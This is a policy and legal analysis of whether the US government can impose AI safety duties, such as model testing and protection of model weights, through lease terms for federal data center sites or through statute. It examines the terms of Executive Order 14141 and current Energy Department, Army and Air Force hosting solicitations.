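# Setting AI safety duties through government compute hosting terms or through statute

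## Government hosting, contracts and statutes: the basic ideas

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The United States government has begun to offer federal land for such centers on military bases and at nuclear sites. Hosting terms are the conditions a government attaches to a lease or other agreement under which a private party runs AI computing on public land or in a state-secured facility. Most lease conditions concern the property itself, such as requirements for cleanup and inspection, but a lease could also require the tenant to guard AI models against theft or to let government experts test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. A legislature can impose the same kinds of duties by statute, as the European Union and some American states have done. A statute binds every firm that meets its definition,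 whether or not the firm rents a site from the government.

One of the largest hosting projects is at Paducah, Kentucky, where the federal government once enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) sets out a plan for a 1.8-gigawatt computing campus there, with more than $100 billion of private money and completion expected in 2031. The department chose Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop and operate the campus, and the utility company NextEra Energy to build and own the power supply. No AI developer is among the named partners. Officials want such projects to speed up AI development and get past growing local opposition to data centers, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Neither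 aim concerns AI safety, so putting safety duties in these leases would add a new purpose to the program.

### Models, compute and sites

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets those numbers by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over text and other data, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, which is why the physical and digital security of data centers matters for AI policy.

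Lawmakers can use training compute as a measurable threshold for safety duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute is a crude measure of danger, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold triggers a notice to the regulator and closer scrutiny, which then informs what precautions are appropriate.

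Part of that scrutiny is model evaluation, or structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. The evaluations discussed here test for national-security or safety risks, such as a model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers.

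Frontier developers are the few companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. The research group Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta among the best-resourced. In May 2026, it estimated that these five together probably still used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Their sites have grown very fast. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Land is a small part of the cost. Builders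 mostly lack large plots that already have a grid connection, water and fiber, and the Department of Energy advertises Paducah as offering these. A government can also supply guards, fences and secured buildings, which matter more as the model weights stored there become more valuable to thieves and foreign states.

The firm that owns a site may not be the firm that trains models on it. Epoch AI's records list SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a former record holder, and Anthropic as its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because much large-scale computing is available remotely through cloud services. This is a problem for hosting terms because the lessee, who signs with the government, is often a builder like Brookfield, while the duties that matter most for safety fall naturally on a developer who has signed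 nothing.

A second difficulty is that a host can see only some of what its customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studied compute providers, the firms that own or operate data centers and make computing available to AI developers. It concluded that a provider could secure models, record how much compute each customer uses, verify some facts about customers and cut off those who break the rules. A provider can probably tell a large training run from ordinary use by looking at billing and basic technical data. It cannot tell whether a customer ran a particular model evaluation unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. A government that only owns the land under the provider's building can see even less. If the government wants models tested, the agreement has to give testers access to the model itself.

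### Lease, procurement contract, executive order, statute

A government can impose a duty on an AI company through at least four instruments.

In a lease, the government is the landlord. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear arsenal, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at its Savannah River site in South Carolina, for a data center with two gigawatts of its own generation (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The military can use a related arrangement called an enhanced use lease, a long commercial lease of land that it does not currently need. Recent Army offers run for up to 50 years, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). The developer must carry out environmental reviews, admit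 government inspectors and restore the land at the end, which is more than a typical private ground lease requires.

In a procurement contract the government is a buyer. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) examines at length the example of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, a two-year prototype deal capped at $200 million. Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, uses the term "regulation by contract" for the wider pattern in which the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals with individual vendors, and those deals bind only the parties who signed them.

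An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It reaches private firms only through powers that the agencies already hold. For example, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the government to develop rules that would require compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. A new president revoked it in January 2025. An order can also tell agencies what terms to put in their leases, as Executive Order 14141 did that same month. The lease then binds the tenant to those terms.

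A statutory duty applies without the firm's signature, so officials do not have to negotiate with each provider. The compute threshold in the EU AI Act applies to any provider within the Act's reach whose model crosses it, and the number of models covered rises as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

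Much of the evidence on regulation by contract comes from procurement and applies only partly to leases. One reason is that the governing law differs. A federal purchase normally falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, which includes standard clauses on matters such as cybersecurity, incident reporting and audits. (The Pentagon's deal with Anthropic was a looser type of agreement that the rulebook doesn't cover, so the parties had to negotiate most of their own protections.) A lease rests on the property law that applies to the agency. For the Energy Department, as Doran and colleagues explain, that means the Atomic Energy Act and the act that set up the department.

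A government also has different leverage as a buyer than as a landlord. A government buyer can end an ordinary procurement contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work, and a contractor who objects must usually keep performing and seek money afterwards. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the president told every federal agency to stop using its products. Tillipman's account of this dispute also gives a reason for caution about using contracts as a safety tool, because the government was using its buying power to remove a developer's restrictions. A landlord's bargaining power is greatest before it signs, when it can still give the site to someone else. Once a tenant has put tens of billions of dollars of equipment on the land, eviction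 is a drastic remedy for both sides, so a buyer's ability to drop a software supplier overnight is poor evidence of what a landlord would do.

### Ruling by command and ruling by wealth

Terence Daintith's *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy* (1982) treated policy as an attempt to change the relative costs of other people's choices. A government that wants fewer imported televisions, for example, can ban or tax them, subsidize domestic sets, or run a campaign urging people to buy domestic ones. The ban and the tax rest on force, usually just the threat of it. The subsidy rests on public wealth, and the campaign rests on the public's respect for the government. Daintith called policy that deploys force *imperium* and policy that deploys the government's wealth or property *dominium*, so an AI statute is imperium and a lease of public land is dominium.

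The names matter because the law developed differently for each. In 1611, English courts told James I that he could not use royal proclamations to restrict new building in London or ban making starch from wheat. Such commands needed an act of Parliament, a requirement meant to protect subjects from an oppressive ruler. Parliament began to control spending because it worried that the king would waste tax money and soon ask for more. As a result, laws about force specify what happens to the individual, while laws about wealth mostly set purposes and amounts and often leave the terms of each deal to the executive.

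Governments have used the gap this leaves. In 1975 a British government with a weak position in Parliament tried to hold down wages by refusing grants and contracts to firms that broke its pay policy, or by writing restrictive terms into those grants and contracts. Daintith argued that this "negative" use of dominium promised at least as much enforcement as conventional regulation and needed no specific legislation. Critics called it unconstitutional but struggled to say why. Daintith thought they were uneasy because the government was exploiting the looser law on wealth, particularly for a policy that meant treating firms differently case by case.

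A lease that goes only to firms willing to have their models tested has the same structure. The parallel is imperfect because the British government was a major customer for many of the firms concerned, whereas an AI company that dislikes federal terms can look for private land. Daintith also observes that the further up a supply chain a government intervenes, the fewer parties it has to deal with and the less certain it can be of the effect at the other end. This fits hosting rather well, since a government can easily administer a handful of leases but will find it harder to know whether their terms change what a developer does two or three contracts away.

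The practice is old and common. McCrudden (2004), in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*, calls it "linkage" and traces it to the 19th century, when governments in Europe and North America used their contracts to address labor standards and unemployment. Sometimes the government backs the contract with a threat of command. Wilken (2023), in *Government by Contract*, discusses a British building-safety scheme under which developers had to accept the government's contract terms or be excluded from the market. A firm in that position hardly signs voluntarily, which blurs the line between imperium and dominium.

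Freeman (2001), in *The Contracting State*, is more hopeful than most about contracts as a regulatory tool. A government can use them to obtain concessions that it could not require by regulation, and the written commitments can give auditors something definite to check. The disadvantages fall largely on people outside the contract. They have no procedural right to join the negotiation and may have no way to enforce the result, and US law exempts government contracts from the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments on it. Freeman also warns that an enforceable contract may bind a government to a bad deal made by its predecessor. For AI safety, such a contract might equally preserve a good deal.

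### The question

One possible safety duty is that a frontier developer must let a public body test each new model for national-security risks before release. Can a government impose the same duty as effectively through a lease as through a law?

A statute can impose the duty on the developer in a single sentence, but a lease to a builder needs a flow-down clause, a term that obliges the signer to impose the same duty on its own tenants, customers or subcontractors. The drafter must also decide how far the duty extends. The procurement scholar Sue Arrowsmith distinguishes conditions that apply only to the contract awarded from those that go beyond it, and conditions that merely secure compliance with existing law from those that demand more. Both distinctions apply to leases. If a term covers only models trained at the leased site, the developer can avoid it by training the next one elsewhere.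 A term covering all of the developer's models, wherever trained, is a large demand to make in return for one plot of land. Where no statute requires testing, the lease creates the duty, so the government cannot rely on existing law to justify it.

The comparison uses seven tests. They conflict with one another, because a duty that an official can impose quickly may also be quick for a successor to drop.

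- Coverage: which developers and which models does the duty reach?
- Acceptance: will the firms that matter sign, and what do they get for it?
- Legality: may the government attach a condition of this kind to its property or its money?
- Speed: how soon can the duty start, and how easily can officials revise it as models change?
- Accountability: can legislators, courts and the public see the terms and contest them?
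- Durability: does the duty survive a change of government?
- Equality: do comparable firms carry comparable burdens?

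## The duties drafted for federal AI leases in January 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for very large AI data centers and listed the terms the leases should contain, which are the fullest set of AI hosting terms on record. President Trump revoked the order that July while expanding access to federal land, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The terms are therefore better evidence of what a government might ask for than of what tenants will accept.

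Safety and security were among the stated reasons for the program. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, told reporters that by about 2028 leading developers would want data centers of up to five gigawatts, and that the most powerful models should be trained and stored securely in the United States. He also warned that AI could help people engineer biological or chemical weapons and carry out cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025).

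### From a list of sites to a lease

The White House's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), set a tight schedule. By February 28, 2025, each department had to identify at least three suitable sites, if possible, and then determine whether it had the legal authority to lease them. By March 31, the departments had to open a competition for the sites, which would close within 30 days. By June 30, they had to announce the winners and develop a framework through which winners could apply for leases. The target dates were January 1, 2026, for starting construction and the end of 2027 for full operation. In *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn called this schedule ambitious because projects of this type often take years to get permits and break ground.

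Officials could raise safety and security well before they drafted a lease. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and the security measures they proposed, including rules on which people and materials could enter. The secretaries of the two departments then had to consider sixteen criteria in section 4(g). Several concern AI: the quality of the planned training, the skill of the scientists, safety and security measures at the site, plans for commercializing model weights, and the effect of the choice on competition among AI firms. Section 4(g) doesn't say how much each criterion counts, so a bidder with excellent security could lose to one with better financing. It also has no criterion for how a bidder tests its models or how well it has worked with outside testers. The closest criterion, "safety and security measures", covers measures taken at the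 site and gives cybersecurity as its example.

Section 4(h) lists ten lease terms. The provision just before the list let winners bring in other companies, and let a data center's owner be a different company from the one that operated it or worked there, if the secretaries judged this consistent with the public interest. Most of the duties fall on "non-Federal parties", which the order defines as private firms that contract with one of the two departments under the scheme. A developer that only rents computing from the tenant is not one of them, and none of the ten terms requires the tenant to pass its duties on to that developer.

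### The five terms that concern AI

The security term, 4(h)(iv), required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security to guard against theft and sabotage, covering everything from the buildings to the model weights. The Commerce Department would choose from existing standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The order did not set a level of protection. A site that can keep out ordinary criminals may have little defense against a foreign intelligence service, and the tenant's costs would depend heavily on which of these threats the standards were meant to address.

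The available security standards were not a good fit. In early 2025, *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reviewed the candidates, including the government's "High" baseline for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data and the top level of the Pentagon's security certification for contractors. It described them as a useful starting point but incomplete protection against the most sophisticated attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. During a long training run, for example, the machines save checkpoints, which are portable copies of the partly trained model, so that the run can restart after a failure. The standards do not adequately cover access to the systems that store these copies.

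The order directed the AI Safety Institute to develop security guidelines for frontier training, but such work was slow to come from anyone. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's analysis of the problem, was published as an initial draft in late July 2026. A legal alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as voluntary for private firms and as groundwork for later guidelines. A lease signed on the order's timetable would therefore have started with general-purpose standards. The government would have had to reopen the lease to get better ones, unless the lease also required the tenant to adopt new standards as they appeared.

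A separate provision, section 4(i), covers computing hardware. The Secretary of Defense had a year to issue regulations protecting hardware on the department's sites, with an annual review and "appropriate penalties", and the Secretary of Energy had to impose substantively the same requirements as far as the law allowed. These are the only penalties that section 4 provides for any of the AI duties. (The provision refers to requirements set under 4(g)(iv), which is a selection criterion. The drafters almost certainly meant the security term, 4(h)(iv).)

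The evaluation term, 4(h)(v), is the closest to a safety-testing law. It required owners or operators of frontier data centers to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site, so that the institute could assess national-security or other significant risks.

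Such a document had a precedent in the memoranda that the institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release and for joint research on testing and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. Both companies were developers that could provide access to their own models. Under the lease term, the signer would be whoever owned or operated the data center, so a builder that signed would be promising to help evaluate its customers' models.

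This duty was only to sign the memorandum. The order set no pass mark for a model, gave the institute no power to delay or stop a release, and attached no penalty to poor cooperation or to ignoring a bad result. It also did not require that testers get access to a model before its public release. Commerce could have asked for any of these terms in the memorandum, but it would have had to negotiate them, perhaps with a company that had already won the site.

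A tenant could meet the evaluation term as written without assessing anything itself, but accounts from the time make the term sound stronger. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* stated that the order "obliges developers to assess" the safety and security risks of AI models. Scientific American (2025), reprinting an E&E News report, wrote that the departments would have to require companies to assess the national-security risks of their projects. The White House's own summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, listed model evaluations among the tenants' contractual obligations.

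The draft lease terms could have been tougher. IFP points out that under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, the Commerce Department can take back money or impose penalties when a recipient breaks the security conditions. An equivalent lease clause might have made a fee, or the right to expand the site, depend on cooperation with testers.

The investor term, 4(h)(vi), gave officials a more direct power. Tenants had to report on the financing of the data center and of the AI models operating in it, as appropriate for judging national-security risks. They also had to limit the involvement or capital of any person whom either secretary chose to restrict on national-security grounds. Neither secretary had a comparable power over dangerous models. The order sets no minimum stake for an investor to be covered, no criteria for exclusion beyond national security,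 and no procedure for an excluded investor to object. A builder would also need to find out who finances its customers, who may not want to disclose this.

The access term, 4(h)(vii), covers using AI as well as checking it. Owners and operators had to take "appropriate steps" to advance the use of AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence, with "appropriate safeguards". These aims come partly from an earlier presidential memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two of the required steps are fairly concrete. Owners and operators had to work with the government on regularly recurring assessments of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites, and commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security purposes at market rates or better.

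The term "implications" covers potential benefits as well as dangers. The White House summary says the evaluations would also look at how models could advance national-security objectives, so the same assessment might lead officials both to worry about a model and to buy it. The order does not specify how often the assessments happen, what follows from them, or whether a developer may keep restrictions on use. A company with limits like Anthropic's on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could argue that "access" means buying the product on its usual conditions. A department could answer that a tenant who withholds a military use has failed to take appropriate steps to advance military preparedness. The reference to safeguards supports the company's argument, though a later administration might read it differently.

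The spare-computing term, 4(h)(viii), required owners or operators of frontier data centers to plan for offering some of their computing to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. The offer would cover computing "not dedicated to supporting frontier AI training" and not allocated under another provision. This could be a large amount, because it seems to include chips that serve finished models to paying customers. But the term required only a plan, with no minimum share, and IFP notes that owners try to run such expensive hardware close to full capacity around the clock.

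The remaining lease terms set construction targets, made tenants pay the full cost of the project, and required new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour. They also required an "appropriate share" of the chips to be American-made, and officials would determine that share for each project. Labor standards such as prevailing wages were criteria for choosing among bids and are not in the list of lease terms, although the White House summary presents them as contractual obligations.

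### Duties about the site, the company and the model

These terms impose three kinds of duty. A site duty governs what happens on the leased land, a company duty governs the firm and its backers, and a model duty governs a trained model, which may later be used anywhere.

| Term | Who has to act | What it covers | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards, 4(h)(iv) | Not specified | Facilities, equipment, data and weights connected with the site | Mainly site |
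| Evaluation memorandum, 4(h)(v) | Owners or operators of frontier data centers | Models developed, run or stored at the site, among others | Model |
| Investor reporting and exclusion, 4(h)(vi) | All non-Federal parties | Money behind the data center and the models operating in it | Company |
| Assessments and government access, 4(h)(vii) | Owners or operators of AI data centers on federal sites | Models developed on federal sites | Model |
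| Spare computing, 4(h)(viii) | Owners or operators of frontier data centers | Computing not dedicated to frontier training | Site |

These kinds of duty differ in who can carry them out and how the government can check compliance. A tenant can put up fences, screen its staff and secure its servers without anyone else's help, and the government can send an inspector. Investor reporting depends on company records, which the tenant has for itself but may not have for its customers. Testing depends on whoever controls the model, which can be transferred off the site over a network.

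The order's requirements are strictest for the site, where it provides for named standards, hardware regulations, yearly reviews and penalties. Its requirements for models are much vaguer, although the risks Chhabra described come from what models can do. This may be partly because a lease controls property, and government landlords have long written security rules for buildings. The institute, by contrast, had only five months of experience with testing agreements.

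### A model trained in two places

Suppose a developer signs a lease for Energy Department land and operates a data center there. It trains a new model on that site and on a private campus at the same time. When the main training run ends, it copies the weights to the private campus and fine-tunes the model there, using a shorter round of training to adjust its behavior or add skills. It then sells access to the model from private servers. Training at both sites at once is realistic, since IFP expects the largest training clusters to span several data centers.

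The evaluation term applies to models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". It almost certainly covers the base model, meaning the version produced by the main training run, because any one of these verbs is enough. Training repeatedly changes the weights, so the model was modified at the site, and copies of it were stored there. Whether it was also "developed" there is open to argument, since the order has no rule on whether part of the development is enough.

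The term also covers models developed or handled "in the course of work performed on the site". The chips on the private campus and the chips on federal land were working on the same training run, so Commerce could argue that everything they produced came out of work on the site. The developer would have trouble claiming that only the federal half of its model was open to testing.

The term is much harder to apply to the fine-tuned product. The developer made it in a private building after the work on federal land had finished, and it has never been on the site. The term covers it only if it counts as the same model as the base. The order defines an AI model, roughly, as a component of an information system that uses computational techniques to turn inputs into outputs. That definition doesn't help decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Commerce could argue that the product is the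 base model at a later stage. The developer could reply that the product has different weights, and that the drafters wrote "modified ... at the site" because they cared where the modification took place. The developer's reading is probably a little better.

Testing the base model is only a partial check on the product that people will use, because fine-tuning can improve a skill such as finding software flaws, or weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

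The other terms give different answers for the same model. The access term covers only models "developed on Federal sites" and omits the words about running and storing, so the developer has a better argument that the split training run puts the model outside this term. But if the base model is covered, the government's access extends to "critical resources derivative of such models", which could well include a fine-tuned version. The government might then have a firmer right to buy the product than to test it for dangers. Read literally, the security term would require the tenant to give a copy of the weights on its private campus the same protection, because those weights were still developed at the federal site. Most tenants would dispute that reading, but without it a thief could target the less protected copy.

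As worded, the evaluation term also covers models that have little to do with the tenant, such as another company's freely available model that a customer downloads and runs at the site for an afternoon.

A drafter could close the main gap by covering any model trained even partly at the site and every model derived from it, wherever the developer trains or sells them. But a developer may build many products on one base model, so a single training run on federal land could bring most of its business under the lease. The developer might then train its base models elsewhere and use the federal site only to serve customers.

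### The meaning of "frontier", and the room left to officials

The evaluation and spare-computing terms bind only the owners or operators of a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could be used to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that approximately matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time of its development. The comparison can be based on the model's performance or on the computing resources used to develop it. The definition sets no fixed computing threshold like the EU's 10^25 operations.

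This definition adjusts as the field advances without anyone having to amend it, and it would not cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. But the order does not specify which measures of performance count or how close "approximately" is, and it appoints no one to decide. That would hardly matter when officials were choosing among gigawatt-scale projects, but it could matter a good deal later in a long lease. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, a data center that equaled it on opening day would have one sixty-fourth of the record three and a half years later. Its owner could then argue that it no longer ran a frontier data center and that the evaluation term had lapsed. A carefully drafted lease would settle at signing whether the term still applies in that situation.

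The Trump administration's executive order of June 2, 2026 was clearer on some of these points. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the order authorized the National Security Agency to determine which systems count as a "covered frontier model". The order also includes a timetable, which the 2025 evaluation term lacked. Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) explains that it encourages developers to share such models with the government 30 days before wider release, though they may decline.

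Officials also had considerable freedom over whether to use the 2025 terms at all. The secretaries had to require them only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities", and only where a term suited the country's defense and security needs or the wider public good. The two departments lease land under different statutes, so one might be able to lawfully demand a term that the other could not, and the same order could have produced two different leases. The second condition was a matter of judgment, so a secretary who believed that the evaluation term would drive away the best bidders could have concluded that requiring it was against the national interest, and left it out.

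At the earlier stages, applicants likewise had to submit security plans only if the secretaries agreed that the requirement served national defense, national security or the public interest, and the same condition applied to the selection criteria. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so if a department had dropped the evaluation term, a rival company or a neighbor could not have relied on the order to sue for its return.

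## What current hosting agreements require and whom they bind

The government has continued to lease land for AI since revoking the January 2025 order. Since the fall of 2025, the Energy Department, the Air Force and the Army have all invited companies to build data centers on their property, and each agency wrote its own terms. Their documents cover foreign ownership, rent, electricity and cleanup in detail but contain little about AI models. The firms that have won the right to negotiate are investors, builders and contractors, and none trains frontier models.

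### The Oak Ridge terms

The most detailed public text is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offers about 245 acres in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Part of the land is next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the rest is around the site of the former K-25 uranium enrichment plant. Bids closed on December 1, 2025. The department treats the deal as a real estate transaction outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Section 3 sets general requirements for any lease. Appendix C, "Possible Mandatory Clauses", contains wording that the department may add depending on the final deal.

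The strictest requirements concern foreign influence. A bidder must be an American company with majority domestic ownership and control, and no "entity of concern" may take part in the project. The term, from the CHIPS and Science Act, covers firms on several government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The Secretary of Energy can add anyone who poses an "unmanageable threat," whether to national security or through intellectual property theft. By bidding, a company certifies that neither it nor any other participant is on these lists.

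The U.S. Department of Energy also requires the bidder and each participant to disclose foreign connections. If the facts change before selection or during the lease, the company must file an update within 15 business days of learning of the change. Appendix C requires advance notice of certain events at the lessee or its project partners, including new directors, new debts to a lender from a "foreign country of concern" such as China, and a sale of related technology to such a country.

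The review of foreign influence continues for the life of the lease. If officials find a risk, they can require the lessee to remove a person or company from the project. If they find a significant risk that they can't reduce enough, they can terminate the lease. The department's decision is "not appealable", so a lessee that has already built on the land could lose it without any appeal inside the department. This doesn't settle whether a court would hear the case. The January 2025 order also let officials exclude investors on national-security grounds, but it set no disclosure deadline and gave them no express power to end the lease over an investor.

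Security requirements are lighter. Neither part of the Oak Ridge land has its own security protocols or access restrictions, and the lessee must pay for a perimeter fence of a type that the U.S. Department of Energy approves. Each bidder must also submit a Security Plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department expects to refine the winner's plan after selection, "based on existing standards", and can later require changes to it or terminate the lease over a risk that the department can't reduce.

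Section 3, the Security Plan instructions and Appendix C do not mention model weights, although the January 2025 order expressly named them. Officials could still ask for the weights to be protected while refining the plan, since weights are an obvious target for cyber theft. Their protection at Oak Ridge therefore depends on what the department negotiates.

The same parts of the document contain no duty to test a model, give testers access to one, report its dangerous abilities or deal with CAISI. The nearest thing is a request that bidders explain how they would get the most AI training or use out of the available power and cooling, which concerns efficiency.

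A signed lease could go further. The U.S. Department of Energy leaves reporting duties to the final lease and reserves the right to impose any requirement needed or desired for compliance with the law and the department's policies. An official who wanted model testing would therefore have some room to ask for it, but would have a much stronger case if they could cite a statute or a written department policy.

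*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of criteria for judging bids. A bidder must meet a floor to be eligible, while a discriminator only improves its chances. At Oak Ridge, freedom from foreign influence is a floor. So is a basic level of security, because officials can reject a bidder over risks they can't reduce. But a bidder gains little from an excellent Security Plan, which is one of 17 items in the project plan. The project plan and the project description share the lowest weight in scoring, and the return to the government and the bidder's finances count most. Cooperation with model testers is neither a floor nor a discriminator. A government worried about deterring bidders could start by giving extra credit for it, and Tillipman warns that a discriminator can later become a floor.

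### Savannah River and the Air Force bases

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) plans a one-gigawatt data center at Savannah River that would run first on natural gas and later on nuclear power. In its July announcement, NNSA stressed that choosing Amentum for negotiations was not a final lease award. Any agreement still depends on permits and on safety and security evaluations. In context, these are evaluations of the project, and NNSA does not mention testing AI models in the announcement.

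The Department of the Air Force opened five bases to bidders in October 2025, from Edwards in California to Robins in Georgia. Only projects that needed more than 100 megawatts and cost at least $500 million qualified. The lessee would pay at least fair market value for the land, and if it built a power plant, the Air Force wanted the right of first refusal on the electricity. The Air Force later extended the search to three bases in Alaska. Most of the newer military projects still had no formal contract, according to *以土地换算力*, 李's 2026 article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn.

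How secure model weights are on a military base depends on where the base's perimeter runs. In the Department of the Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, officials explained that they would try to move the perimeter so that workers could reach the data center without passing through base security. Staff would have to meet the base's own requirements only if this proved impossible. The data centers would mainly serve commercial customers, and the Air Force neither required nor promised that its own units would use them. A data center on these terms might be about as well protected as one on nearby private land.

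### The Army's enhanced use leases

The U.S. Army is further along, having offered 50-year leases at four installations in a January solicitation, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026). It required payment of at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. By submitting a proposal, a company accepted the attached sample lease, whose substantive clauses were not open to further negotiation. The public notice has no term on AI models, but the detailed clauses are in the sample lease, so the notice alone doesn't show whether the Army asks for any testing.

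This way of contracting would work fairly well for a safety duty, because every bidder faces the same clause and none can bargain it away. But the U.S. Army's stated objective was to maximize its financial return from the land, and a duty that made a site less attractive would lower the bids.

In March, the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) named two winners. Carlyle, an investment firm, would develop about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas. CyrusOne, a data center builder owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would develop about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The two firms then began exclusive negotiations to settle "lease and other terms", so the lease was perhaps less fixed than the January notice implied.

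The Army intends to take its rent in computing. In *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data*, published by the news site Truthout, an Army spokesperson said the developers would provide a "key portion" of dedicated computing capacity instead of cash and could sell the excess commercially. The Army would then be a user of the site as well as its landlord, which gives it a practical reason to care about security there. It could run its own software on its share of the chips, but the arrangement doesn't give it any right to examine the models that commercial customers train on the rest.

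It is not entirely clear who will pay for those chips. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that each project would involve billions of dollars. 李, relaying the Financial Times, put each at about $2 billion. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than a twentieth of a one-gigawatt site. Either the figure covers only a first phase, or most of the money will come from someone else, quite possibly the companies that will use the computing. In the second case, the lessee might own little more than the buildings.

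In late November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more installations, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood again, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. These leases would last 25 years with a possible extension, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the notice that the Army will not consider a data center without a power plant. A lessee must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026). That backup power is costly, so the Army is evidently willing to attach expensive duties to its land when they serve its own mission. The absence of AI duties from the public notices therefore probably reflects the Army's priorities, not a belief that bidders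 would refuse any burden.

### Which leases exist

Much of this is still a record of what governments ask for. The table lists the four large projects with a named developer and a published size.

| Site | Firm chosen | Main business | Planned size | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | Investment | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen, 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Government contracting | 1 GW | Lease talks, July 2026 |
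| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | Investment | 3 GW | No definitive agreement, April 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | Building data centers | 1 GW | Exclusive talks, March 2026 |

The latest official statements on Savannah River, Fort Bliss and Dugway describe negotiations and don't report a signed lease. Army officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) in April that they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026), a letter of concern from the local member of Congress, still described the Fort Bliss lease as a proposal in May. Carlyle or CyrusOne could have signed later in the year. Until leases are public, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether an agency has added AI duties that weren't in its solicitation.

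### Why a lease does not bind the developer

Agencies that want a data center campus built choose lessees that can finance and build one. At Oak Ridge, eligible bidders include data center operators, energy companies and established firms with infrastructure experience. AI software is listed only among the skills that a consortium might combine. The AI developer comes in later, as a tenant or as a customer of a cloud company.

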